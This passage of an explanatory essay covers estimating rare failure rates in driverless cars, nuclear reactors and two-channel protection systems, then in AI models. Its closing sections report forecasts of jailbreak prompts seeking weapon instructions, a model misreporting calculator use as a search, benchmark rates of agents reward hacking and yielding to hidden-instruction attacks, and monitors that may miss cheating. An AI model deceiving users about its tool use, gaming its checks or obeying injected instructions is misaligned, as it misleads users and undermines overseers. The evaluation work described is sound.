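| Condition | Expected share of driving, before | Test miles | Expected share, after | Accidents per 1,000 miles, before | Accidents per 1,000 miles, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
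| 1 | 10% | 127 | 22.8% | 6.6 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 10% | 123 | 22.2% | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 40% | 109 | 24.8% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 30% | 76 | 17.7% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 10% | 65 | 12.5% | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The car's predicted accident rate is the average of the five rates, weighted by each condition's share of driving. It rises from 2.29 accidents per 1,000 miles before the test to 2.45 afterward, even though there were no accidents and every condition looks safer than before.

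The prediction gets worse because of how Popov updates the mix. He treats the assessor's initial belief about it as equivalent to 100 miles of experience, 10 of them in condition 1, the most dangerous. Adding the test miles brings the total to 600, with 137 in condition 1. This shift alone would raise the predicted rate to 3.06, but the accident-free miles bring it down to 2.45.

Popov's model and a black-box model, which ignores the conditions, change the assessor's confidence in opposite directions. The assessor starts out 82% confident that the true rate is below 3 per 1,000 miles. This confidence rises to 91% under the black-box model and falls to 76% under Popov's. Popov also tried conservative Bayesian inference, which is cautious only about the prior, and it gave 93%.

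Popov concludes that assessors should probably avoid black-box models for driverless cars. In his example, however, nearly all of the disagreement between the two models comes from the assumption that future driving will resemble the test. If the expected mix of driving stays as it was before the test and only the five accident rates change, the predicted rate falls from 2.29 to 1.95, a figure that Popov does not report but that follows from his inputs. A black-box calculation from the same starting point gives about 2.0.

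That assumption may be wrong, because developers choose where to test. A company might send its cars into the worst conditions because it knows least about them, while its customers drive mostly in condition 3. The test would then provide good evidence about the accident rate in condition 1, but no evidence about how often customers will meet that condition.

The same assumption can make Popov's method predict too low an accident rate. Suppose the cars had driven all 500 miles in condition 3, the safest, again without an accident. Updating the mix as he does would cut the predicted rate to 1.2 per 1,000 miles, about half the original figure, while keeping the original mix would give 2.16. Popov warns that a company could make its cars look safe by testing them in easy conditions, but his method, as used in the example, would lower the predicted rate for a company that did this.

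His more general advice still holds despite this objection. An assessor who keeps separate rates for each condition can combine them to match whatever mix customers are likely to meet, and can see which conditions need more testing. An assessor with only a total has to start again when the mix changes. However, keeping separate rates leaves less data for each condition. Popov's calculation also assumes that safe driving in one condition provides no evidence about any other, whereas the black-box model in effect treats every mile as evidence about all of them. The right assumption is probably somewhere between these two, since some faults would cause trouble in several conditions.

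Waymo's results show how much the mix of cities matters. In its benchmark, human drivers' injury crash rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, while Waymo's own rates are 0.67 and 0.56. Waymo's rate is 90% below the benchmark in San Francisco but 65% below it in Los Angeles. If Waymo moved some of its cars from San Francisco to Los Angeles, its average reduction would shrink even if the cars drove as before.

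Reweighting cannot produce a rate for conditions missing from the record. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars dealt with construction sites. Federal data showed no Waymo crashes at freeway construction sites in Phoenix, so a count of crashes there would not have revealed the problem.

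## Methods that join a model to measurements

Engineers can combine counting with calculation, using measurements for events frequent enough to measure and a model for the rest. They can simulate dangerous situations far more often than they occur, or count near misses and calculate how many would have become accidents. They can also back up a complex system with one so simple that it may contain no faults. These methods can support claims of much lower accident rates than counting alone can, but they require more assumptions.

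### Making rare situations common

Suppose a driverless car crashes only when another vehicle cuts in sharply, which happens on one drive in 10,000, and that the car crashes in a tenth of those cases. The true rate is then one crash in 100,000 drives. A simulator that reproduced ordinary traffic would need about 5 million drives to estimate this rate with a typical error of 14%, because only about 50 of those drives would end in a crash.

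Importance sampling makes the rare situation common in simulation, then corrects the results for the change. The engineer sets the simulator so that a vehicle cuts in on half of all drives, which is 5,000 times as often as in reality. Each crash after a cut-in therefore counts as 1/5,000 of a crash. In 1,000 simulated drives there will be about 500 cut-ins and 50 crashes. Those 50 count as 0.01 of a crash, which gives the correct rate of one crash per 100,000 drives. The estimate is about as precise as one from 5 million ordinary drives.

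The engineer has to know which situations are dangerous, though. Suppose the car also crashes on one in 20,000 drives without a cut-in, because low sun blinds its camera. The true rate is now six in 100,000. But only about 500 of the simulated drives have no cut-in, and there is a 97.5% chance that none of them ends in a crash. If none does, the engineer will report one in 100,000, with a small margin of error. If one does, its large weight will raise the estimate to about one in 500. Over many repetitions the estimates would average out to the true rate, but a single estimate can be far from it.

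### Searching for failures

Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, used an algorithm to find dangerous situations. They tested OpenPilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance system, on a simulated stretch of highway with five other vehicles. A model based on recorded traffic controlled the other vehicles, and the weather varied. Each run lasted up to ten seconds and produced one number, the shortest time to collision, which is how soon the car would have hit something if everything had kept moving as it was.

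Their method, adaptive multilevel splitting, starts with a few hundred ordinary runs. The algorithm discards the safest runs, replaces them with copies of the more dangerous ones, and makes small random changes to the traffic and weather in the copies. It chooses these changes so that the runs still follow the traffic model, except that all of them are now at least as dangerous as the current threshold. Then it tightens the threshold and repeats. If a tenth of the runs pass each threshold, four stages are enough to reach an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000:

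P(failure) = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1

This resembles the multiplication in a fault tree but doesn't assume independence. Each factor is the measured chance that a run that has reached one level of danger will reach the next. If failures were ten times rarer, the algorithm would need one more stage, while ordinary simulation would need ten times as many runs.

Norden and colleagues then trained a second model to generate more failures like those the search had found, and weighted the results as in importance sampling. Ordinary simulation would have needed about 100 times as many runs to be as precise for dangerous events, but it was more efficient than the splitting method for events more common than about 1 in 1,000.

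A run counted as a failure if the time to collision fell below a tenth of a second, so failures included some very narrow escapes. OpenPilot failed in about one run in 10,000, or once in 1,250 miles. The study compared the splitting method with about 160,000 ordinary runs, which would contain only about 16 failures at that rate. This comparison was possible because OpenPilot failed fairly often. For a much safer car, the splitting method should save more computation, but checking its answer by ordinary simulation would also take much more.

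The search also showed that most failures happened in direct sunlight or heavy rain. In one crash, the sun blinded the camera, and the perception software correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planning software did not allow enough for this uncertainty and made the car accelerate into the one ahead. Neither program had failed badly by itself, so testing them separately would probably have missed the problem.

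In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Feng and colleagues applied the same idea to a real car. They trained simulated vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres at the moments when these mattered most. The automated car then drove around physical test tracks while responding to the simulated vehicles. They reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The method removed the need to simulate the car's hardware and handling, but the traffic was still simulated.

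### Errors in the simulated world

An efficient search estimates the failure rate in the simulator, which may differ from the rate on the road. If the simulator assumes that sharp cut-ins happen on one drive in 10,000, but they actually happen on one in 2,000, the crash rate from cut-ins is five times the estimate. Running more simulated drives would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. Norden and colleagues accept that no search algorithm can make up for unrealistic images or drivers.

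The simulator had no radar, which most cars with OpenPilot use to help detect other vehicles, so a real car might have avoided some of the simulated crashes. OpenPilot had driven more than 10 million real miles, but with drivers who could take over. Comma AI had claimed about one takeover per hour, but nobody knew how many of those takeovers had prevented a crash, so the road record could not confirm or refute a rate of one failure in 1,250 miles.

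In *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020), Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues doubt that anyone can build an accurate enough simulator and show that it is accurate. They propose measuring the road and the car's perception separately, and making pessimistic assumptions about everything else. In their example, a car on a straight road has to stop for stationary objects. If there is fewer than one object per 100 km, and the car misses fewer than one in 1,000, it will have fewer than one collision per 100,000 km.

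If the doubt about each of the two measurements is 2.5%, the doubt about the collision rate is at most 5%. By the rule of three, driving alone would require 300,000 km without a collision to give the same confidence. Measuring the miss rate would require about 3,700 objects without a miss, and a car would have to drive at least 370,000 km to meet that many by chance. The method therefore saves driving only if the testers can place objects in front of the car or find them in existing recordings, and those objects are as hard to see as the ones on real roads.

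A camera takes many pictures as the car approaches an object, which makes the miss rate harder to define. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, point out that a single missed detection may be harmless, because the car can brake a little harder afterward, while repeated misses can cause a collision. Suppose a detector misses an object in one picture in ten, and the car crashes only after five misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance of a crash is 1 in 100,000. If whatever hides the object lasts for the whole approach, the chance is 1 in 10. Vaicenavicius and colleagues avoid choosing between these figures by using the chance of a miss in the picture where the detector does best as an upper limit. The chance of missing the object in every picture can't be higher than that.

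*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) takes a similarly cautious approach to computer models of a whole vehicle. It replaces the perception system with detection rates measured in different situations, each given as a range. If every range contains the true rate, errors in those rates can't make the calculated safety too optimistic. To be 95% confident in 100 ranges at once, the analyst needs 99.95% confidence in each. But the ranges come from test data, so they could all be wrong if the test images were clearer than those the camera takes in service.

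The mix of conditions in a test can also be wrong. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs reports an accuracy of 94%, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs reports 86%. With Germany's ratio of about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%. Either tester could have got this figure by reweighting the results to match that ratio.

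A train or a car operates under far more conditions, and many of them are related, as snow is to winter. In Wiesbrock's method, the analyst specifies how often each condition occurs and how some depend on others, and algorithms calculate the probabilities of the combinations. Testers can draw representative cases from this model, or reweight old results when the expected conditions change. The method makes the assumptions about operating conditions explicit so that other people can check them, but someone still has to compare them with real data.

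A model may need numbers that can't be measured. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, model a car that moves between eight states, depending on whether it is at an intersection, whether it is driving fast, and whether a hazard requires it to brake. They estimated how often cars change state from recordings of human drivers. But they could not measure how often the car's driving software would respond wrongly to a hazard it had detected, so they tried different values. The chance of an accident in 9,100 hours was more than 3% with an assumed failure rate of 10⁻⁵, and well below 1% with 10⁻⁶. Developers can use the model to see which number matters most and to set a target for their software, but it can't predict the accident rate until somebody measures the software's failure rate.

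### Near misses at reactors

Nuclear analysts can avoid some of these guesses by starting with dangerous events that really happened. A precursor might be a loss of outside power, or the discovery that a backup pump would not have worked. For each one, the analyst uses a risk model to calculate the chance that it would have led to core damage, given what had already gone wrong. Adding up these chances gives an expected number of accidents, and dividing by the operating time gives a rate:

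Accident rate ≈ sum of the chances that each precursor becomes an accident / reactor-years

Suppose (with invented figures) that there were 20 precursors and no accidents in 1,000 reactor-years. Fifteen of the precursors had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming an accident, four had a 1 in 100 chance, and one had a 1 in 10 chance. These chances add up to 0.155 expected accidents, or about one per 6,500 reactor-years. Using only the fact that there were no accidents, the rule of three would put the rate below about one per 330 reactor-years. Nearly two-thirds of the precursor estimate comes from the event with the 1 in 10 chance. If that chance was really 1 in 3, the estimated rate would be two and a half times as high.

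Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, used this method to compare groups of countries. They separated the best-known accidents from the other precursors in their estimates.

| Region | Reactor-years | Core damage per 10,000 reactor-years, from the best-known events | From other precursors, with 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, all years | 4,300 | 2.3 (Three Mile Island) | 2.5 (1.4 to 3.6) |
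| US, from 1980 | 3,440 | None | 0.6 (0.4 to 0.8) |
| Northern and western Europe, Canada | 5,500 | None | 1.1 (0.7 to 1.5) |
| Japan, South Korea, India | 2,800 | 12.1 (Fukushima Daiichi and Daini) | 1.4 (0.7 to 2.1) |
| Eastern Europe | 2,300 | 4.3 (Chernobyl) | 4.8 (3.0 to 6.1) |

The US rate since 1980 is about one in 17,000 reactor-years, close to the average of one in 20,000 that PRAs give for operating US plants. Wheatley and colleagues take this as support for the PRA figures, but the support is partial because the chances assigned to the US precursors also came from PRA models. If those models overrate a plant's backup systems, both estimates will be too low. The independent evidence is the frequency of the precursors, with more than 300 recorded since 1980. Outside the US, Wheatley and colleagues derived the chances from each event's score on an international severity scale, which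 they call very imprecise.

They also conclude that the US rate fell by about a factor of 100 after Three Mile Island. The averages in the table imply a smaller fall. Even excluding Three Mile Island, the precursors imply a rate of roughly one in 1,000 reactor-years before 1980, about 17 times the later rate. This is still a large improvement, which a count of US accidents could not have shown because there was only one accident.

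Actual accidents are hard to include without overstating the risk. The NRC gave Three Mile Island a probability of 1 because the core melted, but a valve that stuck open that day might have closed. Wheatley and colleagues warn that assigning accidents a probability of 1 leads to double counting. Suppose ten similar events each had a 1 in 10 chance of becoming an accident, and one did. The expected number of accidents was 1, but counting the accident as 1 and the other nine events as 0.1 each gives 1.9.

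A record of precursors can also lack a warning of the accident that matters most. Without the events at the two Fukushima plants, the estimate for Japan, South Korea and India would be 1.4 per 10,000 reactor-years, about a tenth of the estimate that includes them. The flood at Blayais was a better warning than any failed pump, but it happened in France, so it is counted in a different row of the table.

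### From traffic conflicts to crashes

Traffic engineers also use near misses, which they call conflicts. A conflict is an encounter in which two road users would have collided within a second or two if neither had braked or swerved. Cameras at a busy intersection can record many conflicts in the time it takes to see one crash. Engineers could estimate the number of crashes by multiplying the number of conflicts by a fixed ratio of crashes to conflicts, but that ratio may differ between intersections.

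Another approach is to measure how close each conflict came to a crash and extrapolate. Suppose that, in a year, 490 encounters at an intersection came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, 70 within 1 second and 10 within half a second. The number falls by a factor of seven with each half-second. If that pattern held, about 1.4 encounters a year would reach zero seconds, which means a crash. Real studies fit a curve from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the size of a thousand-year flood from a few decades of river levels.

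The last step extends the curve beyond the near-miss data, where it can be wrong even if it fits the milder conflicts well. If drivers react much more strongly when a collision is half a second away, the final factor might be 20 instead of seven, and the intersection would have one crash every two years. Norden and colleagues saw a similar change in their simulations, where events became much rarer once the time to collision fell to about a second. A curve fitted only to milder events would probably have predicted too many failures.

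Extrapolation from conflicts to crashes works best when both have the same causes and only chance determines which conflicts become crashes. It works badly when the causes differ. For example, most conflicts might involve attentive drivers who brake late, while the fatal crashes involve drivers who have fallen asleep and don't brake at all. Better brakes would then reduce conflicts but have little effect on fatal crashes.

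A driverless car can have the same problem. If it recognises pedestrians but reacts slowly, it will have many near misses before it hits someone. If it fails to recognise a person lying in the road, it may have no near misses of that kind, because few people lie in the road and the car doesn't brake for those who do. An update that made the car react faster would reduce near misses, and an assessor might wrongly conclude that the risk to people the car fails to recognise had fallen by the same proportion. Analysts can check for this by comparing the causes of the near misses with the causes of any crashes, but for the rarest accidents there may be no crashes to compare.

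### A complex channel and a simple one

Other methods try to calculate the reliability of a system with a backup without assuming that the main system and the backup fail independently. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives a way to do this when the backup is very simple. Its example is the pair of protection systems at Sizewell B. One used software with about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. The other was built in hardware and was simple enough that it might have no design faults.

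The complex channel, A, and the simple one, B, can each shut the reactor down alone, so the system fails only if both fail on the same demand. Testers can measure p_A, the probability that A fails on a demand. The assessor estimates p_B, the probability that B contains any fault that could ever make it fail. Littlewood and Rushby call a channel without such faults "perfect".

If B is perfect, the system cannot fail. If B is imperfect, they assume the worst, which is that B fails whenever A does. The system's failure probability is therefore at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect:

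P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails if B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B

The last step replaces the probability that A fails, given that B is imperfect, with p_A. This is valid because B either contains a fault or doesn't, and that does not change from one demand to the next. If the assessor already knows p_A, learning that B has a fault somewhere gives no information about whether A will fail on this demand. The replacement would be wrong if the condition were that B fails on the same demand, because a demand that is hard for one channel is often hard for the other.

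Suppose channel A fails once in 1,000 demands, and one in 100 channels built like B has a fault. If B has no fault, the system never fails. If B has one, the system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, so the average is at most one failure in 100,000 demands. By the rule of three, supporting this figure by testing the complete system would take 300,000 demands without a failure, but testing A takes only 3,000. The evidence about B comes from studying its design, for instance with a formal proof. The calculation leaves out failures from worn-out hardware, which Littlewood and Rushby consider easier to assess.

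The result is an average over what the assessor doesn't know about B, so it may not be the failure rate of any real plant. B either has a fault or doesn't, and every plant with the same design has the same B. If B has a fault, all of those plants could be 100 times more likely to fail on a demand than calculated.

In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood extend the argument to computers that run continuously and must finish each calculation by a deadline. Channel A might miss a deadline once in 1,000 hours. Channel B does only the essential work, in a fixed order, so engineers can calculate the longest time it could take. If that analysis has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, both channels miss the same deadline at most once in a million hours on average. This bound covers only timing and assumes the deadlines are correct.

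### Doubt about the two numbers

In practice nobody knows p_A or p_B exactly, and the errors in the two estimates may be correlated. Suppose an assessor thinks there is an even chance that the engineers understood the plant well. If they did, p_A is 0.0002 and p_B is 0.002. If they did not, p_A is 0.0018 and p_B is 0.018. The averages are again 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, but the correct figure is 64% higher than their product, which was also too low for the reactor with a stormy season.

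Littlewood and Rushby argue that such a link can only come from something the channels share, such as a misunderstood requirement. They therefore add a separate probability, C, that a shared fault disables both channels:

P(system fails) ≤ C + p_A × p_B

They suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, which matches a limit in British nuclear guidance. With the earlier figures, the total is about 2 in 100,000. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter, works through a case in which p_B is ten times lower. The total falls only to 1.1 in 100,000, because C makes up nearly all of it. Even if p_A and p_B were both 1 in 10,000, making their product 1 in 100 million, the total would be slightly above 1 in 100,000.

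An incident on an Airbus A340 shows why the shared term matters. In February 2005, two of its engines stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because their feed tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the one that seemed healthier was in charge. It calculated the right commands but could not send them. A separate device also monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both control computers had failed. The designers had misjudged how to check a control computer's health, and that one mistake disabled both the control and the warning. The aircraft landed safely in Amsterdam.

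Littlewood later worked with Andrey Povyakalo on a method that needs no assumption about how the doubts are related. Its rule is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that p_B is too, the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. The rule does not limit how high the failure probability could be if the system falls in the remaining 15%. If it were 1 in 1,000, the overall failure probability would be about 1 in 6,700, which is 15,000 times the claim.

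Evidence for p_B is also scarce. Littlewood and Rushby think that values from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 are credible for carefully verified software, but admit that nobody has experience in assessing them. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula for development methods, an assessor who had only the record of similar projects would need to see 98 fault-free channels in a row to reach a 99% chance that the next one is perfect. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues relax the requirement to "quasi-perfect", which allows a channel that could fail but almost never will.

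Popov (2021) shows in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system* that the pessimistic assumption about B can become optimistic once testing begins. Under this assumption, an imperfect B fails whenever channel A does. If A fails once during a test and B works, it follows that B must be perfect and the system can never fail. In reality, B may have a fault that affects other demands. Popov finds that the assumption stays conservative when a test produces no failures at all, but may not after some failures, so an assessor can't safely use it to update the estimate from every test result.

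### Why learned perception is hard to guard

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* why this design usually doesn't suit a driverless car, where channel A would be a complex driving system and channel B a simple safety monitor. The monitor can use ordinary physics to check whether a planned manoeuvre would hit anything, but it first needs to know where everything is. On a public road, that generally takes a perception system trained on examples. If the monitor has the wrong positions, it can do the check correctly and still approve a manoeuvre that causes a collision.

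In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona as she walked a bicycle across the road. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then alternated between "vehicle" and "other", and later chose "bicycle". Because the classification kept changing, the software never correctly predicted her path. A monitor that relied on the same tracking would not have predicted the collision or acted to prevent it.

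Giving the monitor its own trained perception system would help, but it would not make Littlewood and Rushby's calculation useful. The monitor's perception system is almost certain to misread some input, so p_B is practically 1, and the limit on the whole system's failure probability is just p_A. The monitor may still prevent many crashes, but to calculate how many, an assessor would need to know how often both perception systems fail together, which is the same problem as with separately written programs.

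A simpler monitor might avoid machine learning and brake when radar detects something directly ahead. Engineers could perhaps show that it does this perfectly, but it would protect against only some crashes. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US government study that sorted human drivers' accidents into 37 categories, and tests in which automatic emergency brakes did nothing to prevent side-on collisions at intersections. A perfect monitor that covered 40% of the situations in which the main system fails would reduce the failure rate by only 40%.

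False alarms make the design harder still because, when either channel can stop the system, a fault in either can stop it unnecessarily. An unnecessary reactor shutdown costs money, but a car that brakes hard without need may be hit from behind. A less sensitive monitor reduces this risk but misses more real dangers.

Some learned systems can have a simple guard because the guard doesn't need to recognise anything. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace. Conventional navigation and guidance systems can locate the drone and turn it back at the boundary, whatever the AI does. Designers can sometimes change the job to make a simple guard possible. For example, running an automated shuttle bus on its own closed track, rather than on a street shared with pedestrians, removes the need for sophisticated perception.

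## Measuring how often AI models and agents fail

General-purpose AI models handle so many requests that even a very low failure rate produces many failures. If a model completes 10,000 test runs without failing, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 3 in 10,000. That would still allow up to about 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Showing that a billion uses would produce fewer than 1,000 failures would take about 3 million runs without a failure, and somebody would have to check every answer.

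Collecting more answers doesn't help much if they come from only a few prompts. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) analysed 9,000 answers from each model, 100 to each of 90 prompts. Even if all 9,000 had been safe, 1 in 30 untested prompts could still cause a failure every time. The ratio between two models' failure rates also changed with the definition of failure, because the broader definitions counted gibberish as a failure.

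AI developers have an advantage over reactor operators because their systems accumulate exposure very quickly. A failure that happens once in ten million uses will happen about 100 times in a billion. A developer can therefore measure its rate soon after release if somebody notices the failures, but estimating the rate before release is harder.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A typical safety test samples one answer to each prompt and records whether it was harmful. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead estimated the probability that each prompt would produce a harmful answer. A prompt that produces one once in 1,000 tries will nearly always look safe in a one-answer test, but a user who keeps trying it can eventually get a harmful answer.

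The riskiest prompt in a large sample is usually riskier than the riskiest in a small one. Jones and colleagues found that the highest risk rises in a regular pattern as the sample grows. This invented example shows the pattern.

| Number of prompts | Chance that the riskiest one gets a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸) | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) | Test |
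| 10,000 | 1 in 100 (10⁻²) | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 (10⁻¹) | Forecast |

In the test, the exponent halves from 8 to 4 when the number of prompts grows tenfold, so the analyst assumes that it will go on halving. If Q(n) is the chance for the riskiest of n prompts, the general rule is

−log Q(n) = C / nᵏ

The analyst fits the constants C and k to the ten riskiest prompts in the test. The rule comes from extreme value theory, which traffic engineers also use to extrapolate from near misses to crashes.

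To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to elicit instructions for making it. They then used between 100 and 1,000 of these prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000. They mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because they could calculate this from the model's word-by-word probabilities without generating any answers.

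The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, the figure was 86%. Underestimates, the more dangerous kind of error, made up only 34% of the forecasts.

The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. But most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average error was still less than two percentage points.

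Defining harm as one particular sentence is narrow, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for keywords that indicate harm. In that experiment, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the riskiest prompt would elicit a harmful answer more than half the time.

A model can also be dangerous when each prompt is very unlikely to get a harmful answer, because small risks add up over many prompts. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, and their forecasts from 1,000 prompts were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average.

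The extrapolation should fail if the rarest failures have a different cause from the ones in the test. If one prompt in 50,000 is in an obscure format that defeats the model's safety training, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of containing none of them, and the ten riskiest prompts it does contain won't show that they exist. Jones and colleagues accept that a test may be too small to reach the extreme tail, and that relying on ten prompts makes the forecast sensitive to chance.

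Jones and colleagues also drew the test prompts and the "deployment" prompts from the same source. Real attackers change their prompts when they see what works, and ordinary users find new uses for a model. The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale, while going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a millionfold increase. They expect the pattern to continue that far but had no data to check it.

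### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Developers can test a model on real conversations instead of inventing prompts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI takes recent conversations with its current model, removes the last reply and has the new model write one instead. Another model grades the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about using a tool. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast. After the release, OpenAI grades real conversations with the new model in the same way and compares the results with the forecast.

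OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tests its forecasting method mainly on GPT-5.4. OpenAI finalized the forecasts before looking at the results, although they included a change it made to the method after the release. It also applied the method in hindsight to three earlier models, and used about 1.3 million conversations in all. The paper reports a median error of a factor of 1.5.

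Among kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 84% of the time. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, cover only disallowed content. For disallowed content, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the existing tests 54%.

However, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the model before it. The simulation was closer to the actual rate for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least that factor, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. Still, a developer who assumes no change can never predict that a new model will be worse.

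One forecast was too low by a factor of about 21. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 replies, and the graders found 35.2. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this to the user as a search. The researchers attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation's software and the live service. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live service, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

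The same graders produced both the forecasts and the later counts, so a kind of deception they can't recognise would be missing from both, and the two would still agree. OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure failures that happen less than once in 200,000 messages, though a failure just below that rate could still happen nearly 5,000 times in a billion messages.

Researchers outside the company can't use its private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. With WildChat, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. Predictions based on it correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less about 64% of the time, so old public data give outsiders a little information.

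### New users, tools and versions

Replaying conversations works only while people keep using the model in much the same way. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next. Some of this variation came from OpenAI changing the model's instructions, so a "failure rate for GPT-5.4" is partly an average over several slightly different systems.

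New tools are harder to test, because old conversations contain no examples of their use. Even familiar tools are hard to simulate, since an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, each depending on files or websites that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

For its coding agents, OpenAI therefore had a second model, which had access to the original code and past tool calls, simulate the tools' responses. When another model was shown a real record and a simulated one and asked which was real, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But both the simulator and the judge were versions of GPT-5.4, so they may share blind spots.

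A developer also has little time to build up a record for any one version. OpenAI's four releases in the study were all in service within about eight months. In that time, a busy chatbot can receive enough messages for its developer to measure common failures, but an agent that a few companies use for long, risky tasks may be out of date before anyone has seen it fail.

### Twenty-five chances to cheat

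Most published safety tests use scenarios chosen because they might cause a failure. On 1 December, Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 such benchmarks. The company pays for these tests itself, though it also does private evaluations for AI developers.

One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a weakness in how its work is checked instead of doing the task. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 4.1%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

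These rates apply to situations that offer a chance to cheat. To predict how often an agent will cheat at work, an employer also needs to know how often such chances arise, which the tracker doesn't show. According to Gray Swan's report, agents meet them many times a day. If an agent met ten a day, and they were as tempting as the ones in the test, a model with a rate of 0.8% would cheat about once every 12 days and one with a rate of 62.8% about six times a day.

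The average can also hide a serious weakness. A model that cheated in 20% of runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would have an average cheating rate of 0.8%. A company whose work mostly resembled that scenario would see about 25 times the published rate. Running each scenario more often would make the 0.8% more precise, but it wouldn't show how the model behaves in a scenario that wasn't tested.

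The large gap between the best and worst models is more informative than either figure alone. A company choosing between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash has good reason to expect less cheating from GPT-6.2 Astra, unless its work is very unlike the test scenarios. Smaller gaps are less reliable. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on other tasks with tempting shortcuts and found cheating rates from 0% to 13.9%. Because it also tested different models, comparing the two sets of results can't show how much of the difference in rates came from the tasks.

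Another benchmark in the tracker measures how often hidden instructions in a web page or document take control of an agent. iAfrica reports that attacks on the best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If every attack had the same independent chance of success, Gemini's rate would be about 1 in 640 per attack. Here too, the risk in use depends on how many attacks the agent encounters, and attackers will send more of the kinds that work.

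Counts of cheating also depend on the person or tool looking for it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used an AI monitor to find cheating in its own tests and treats its figures as lower limits because the monitor may miss some. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that its counts reflect what its review tool detected. The Decoder reports that the British institute also expects that the harm could grow even if the rate stays the same, because a more capable model can do more damage each time it cheats.

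### The cybersecurity tests that reached real systems

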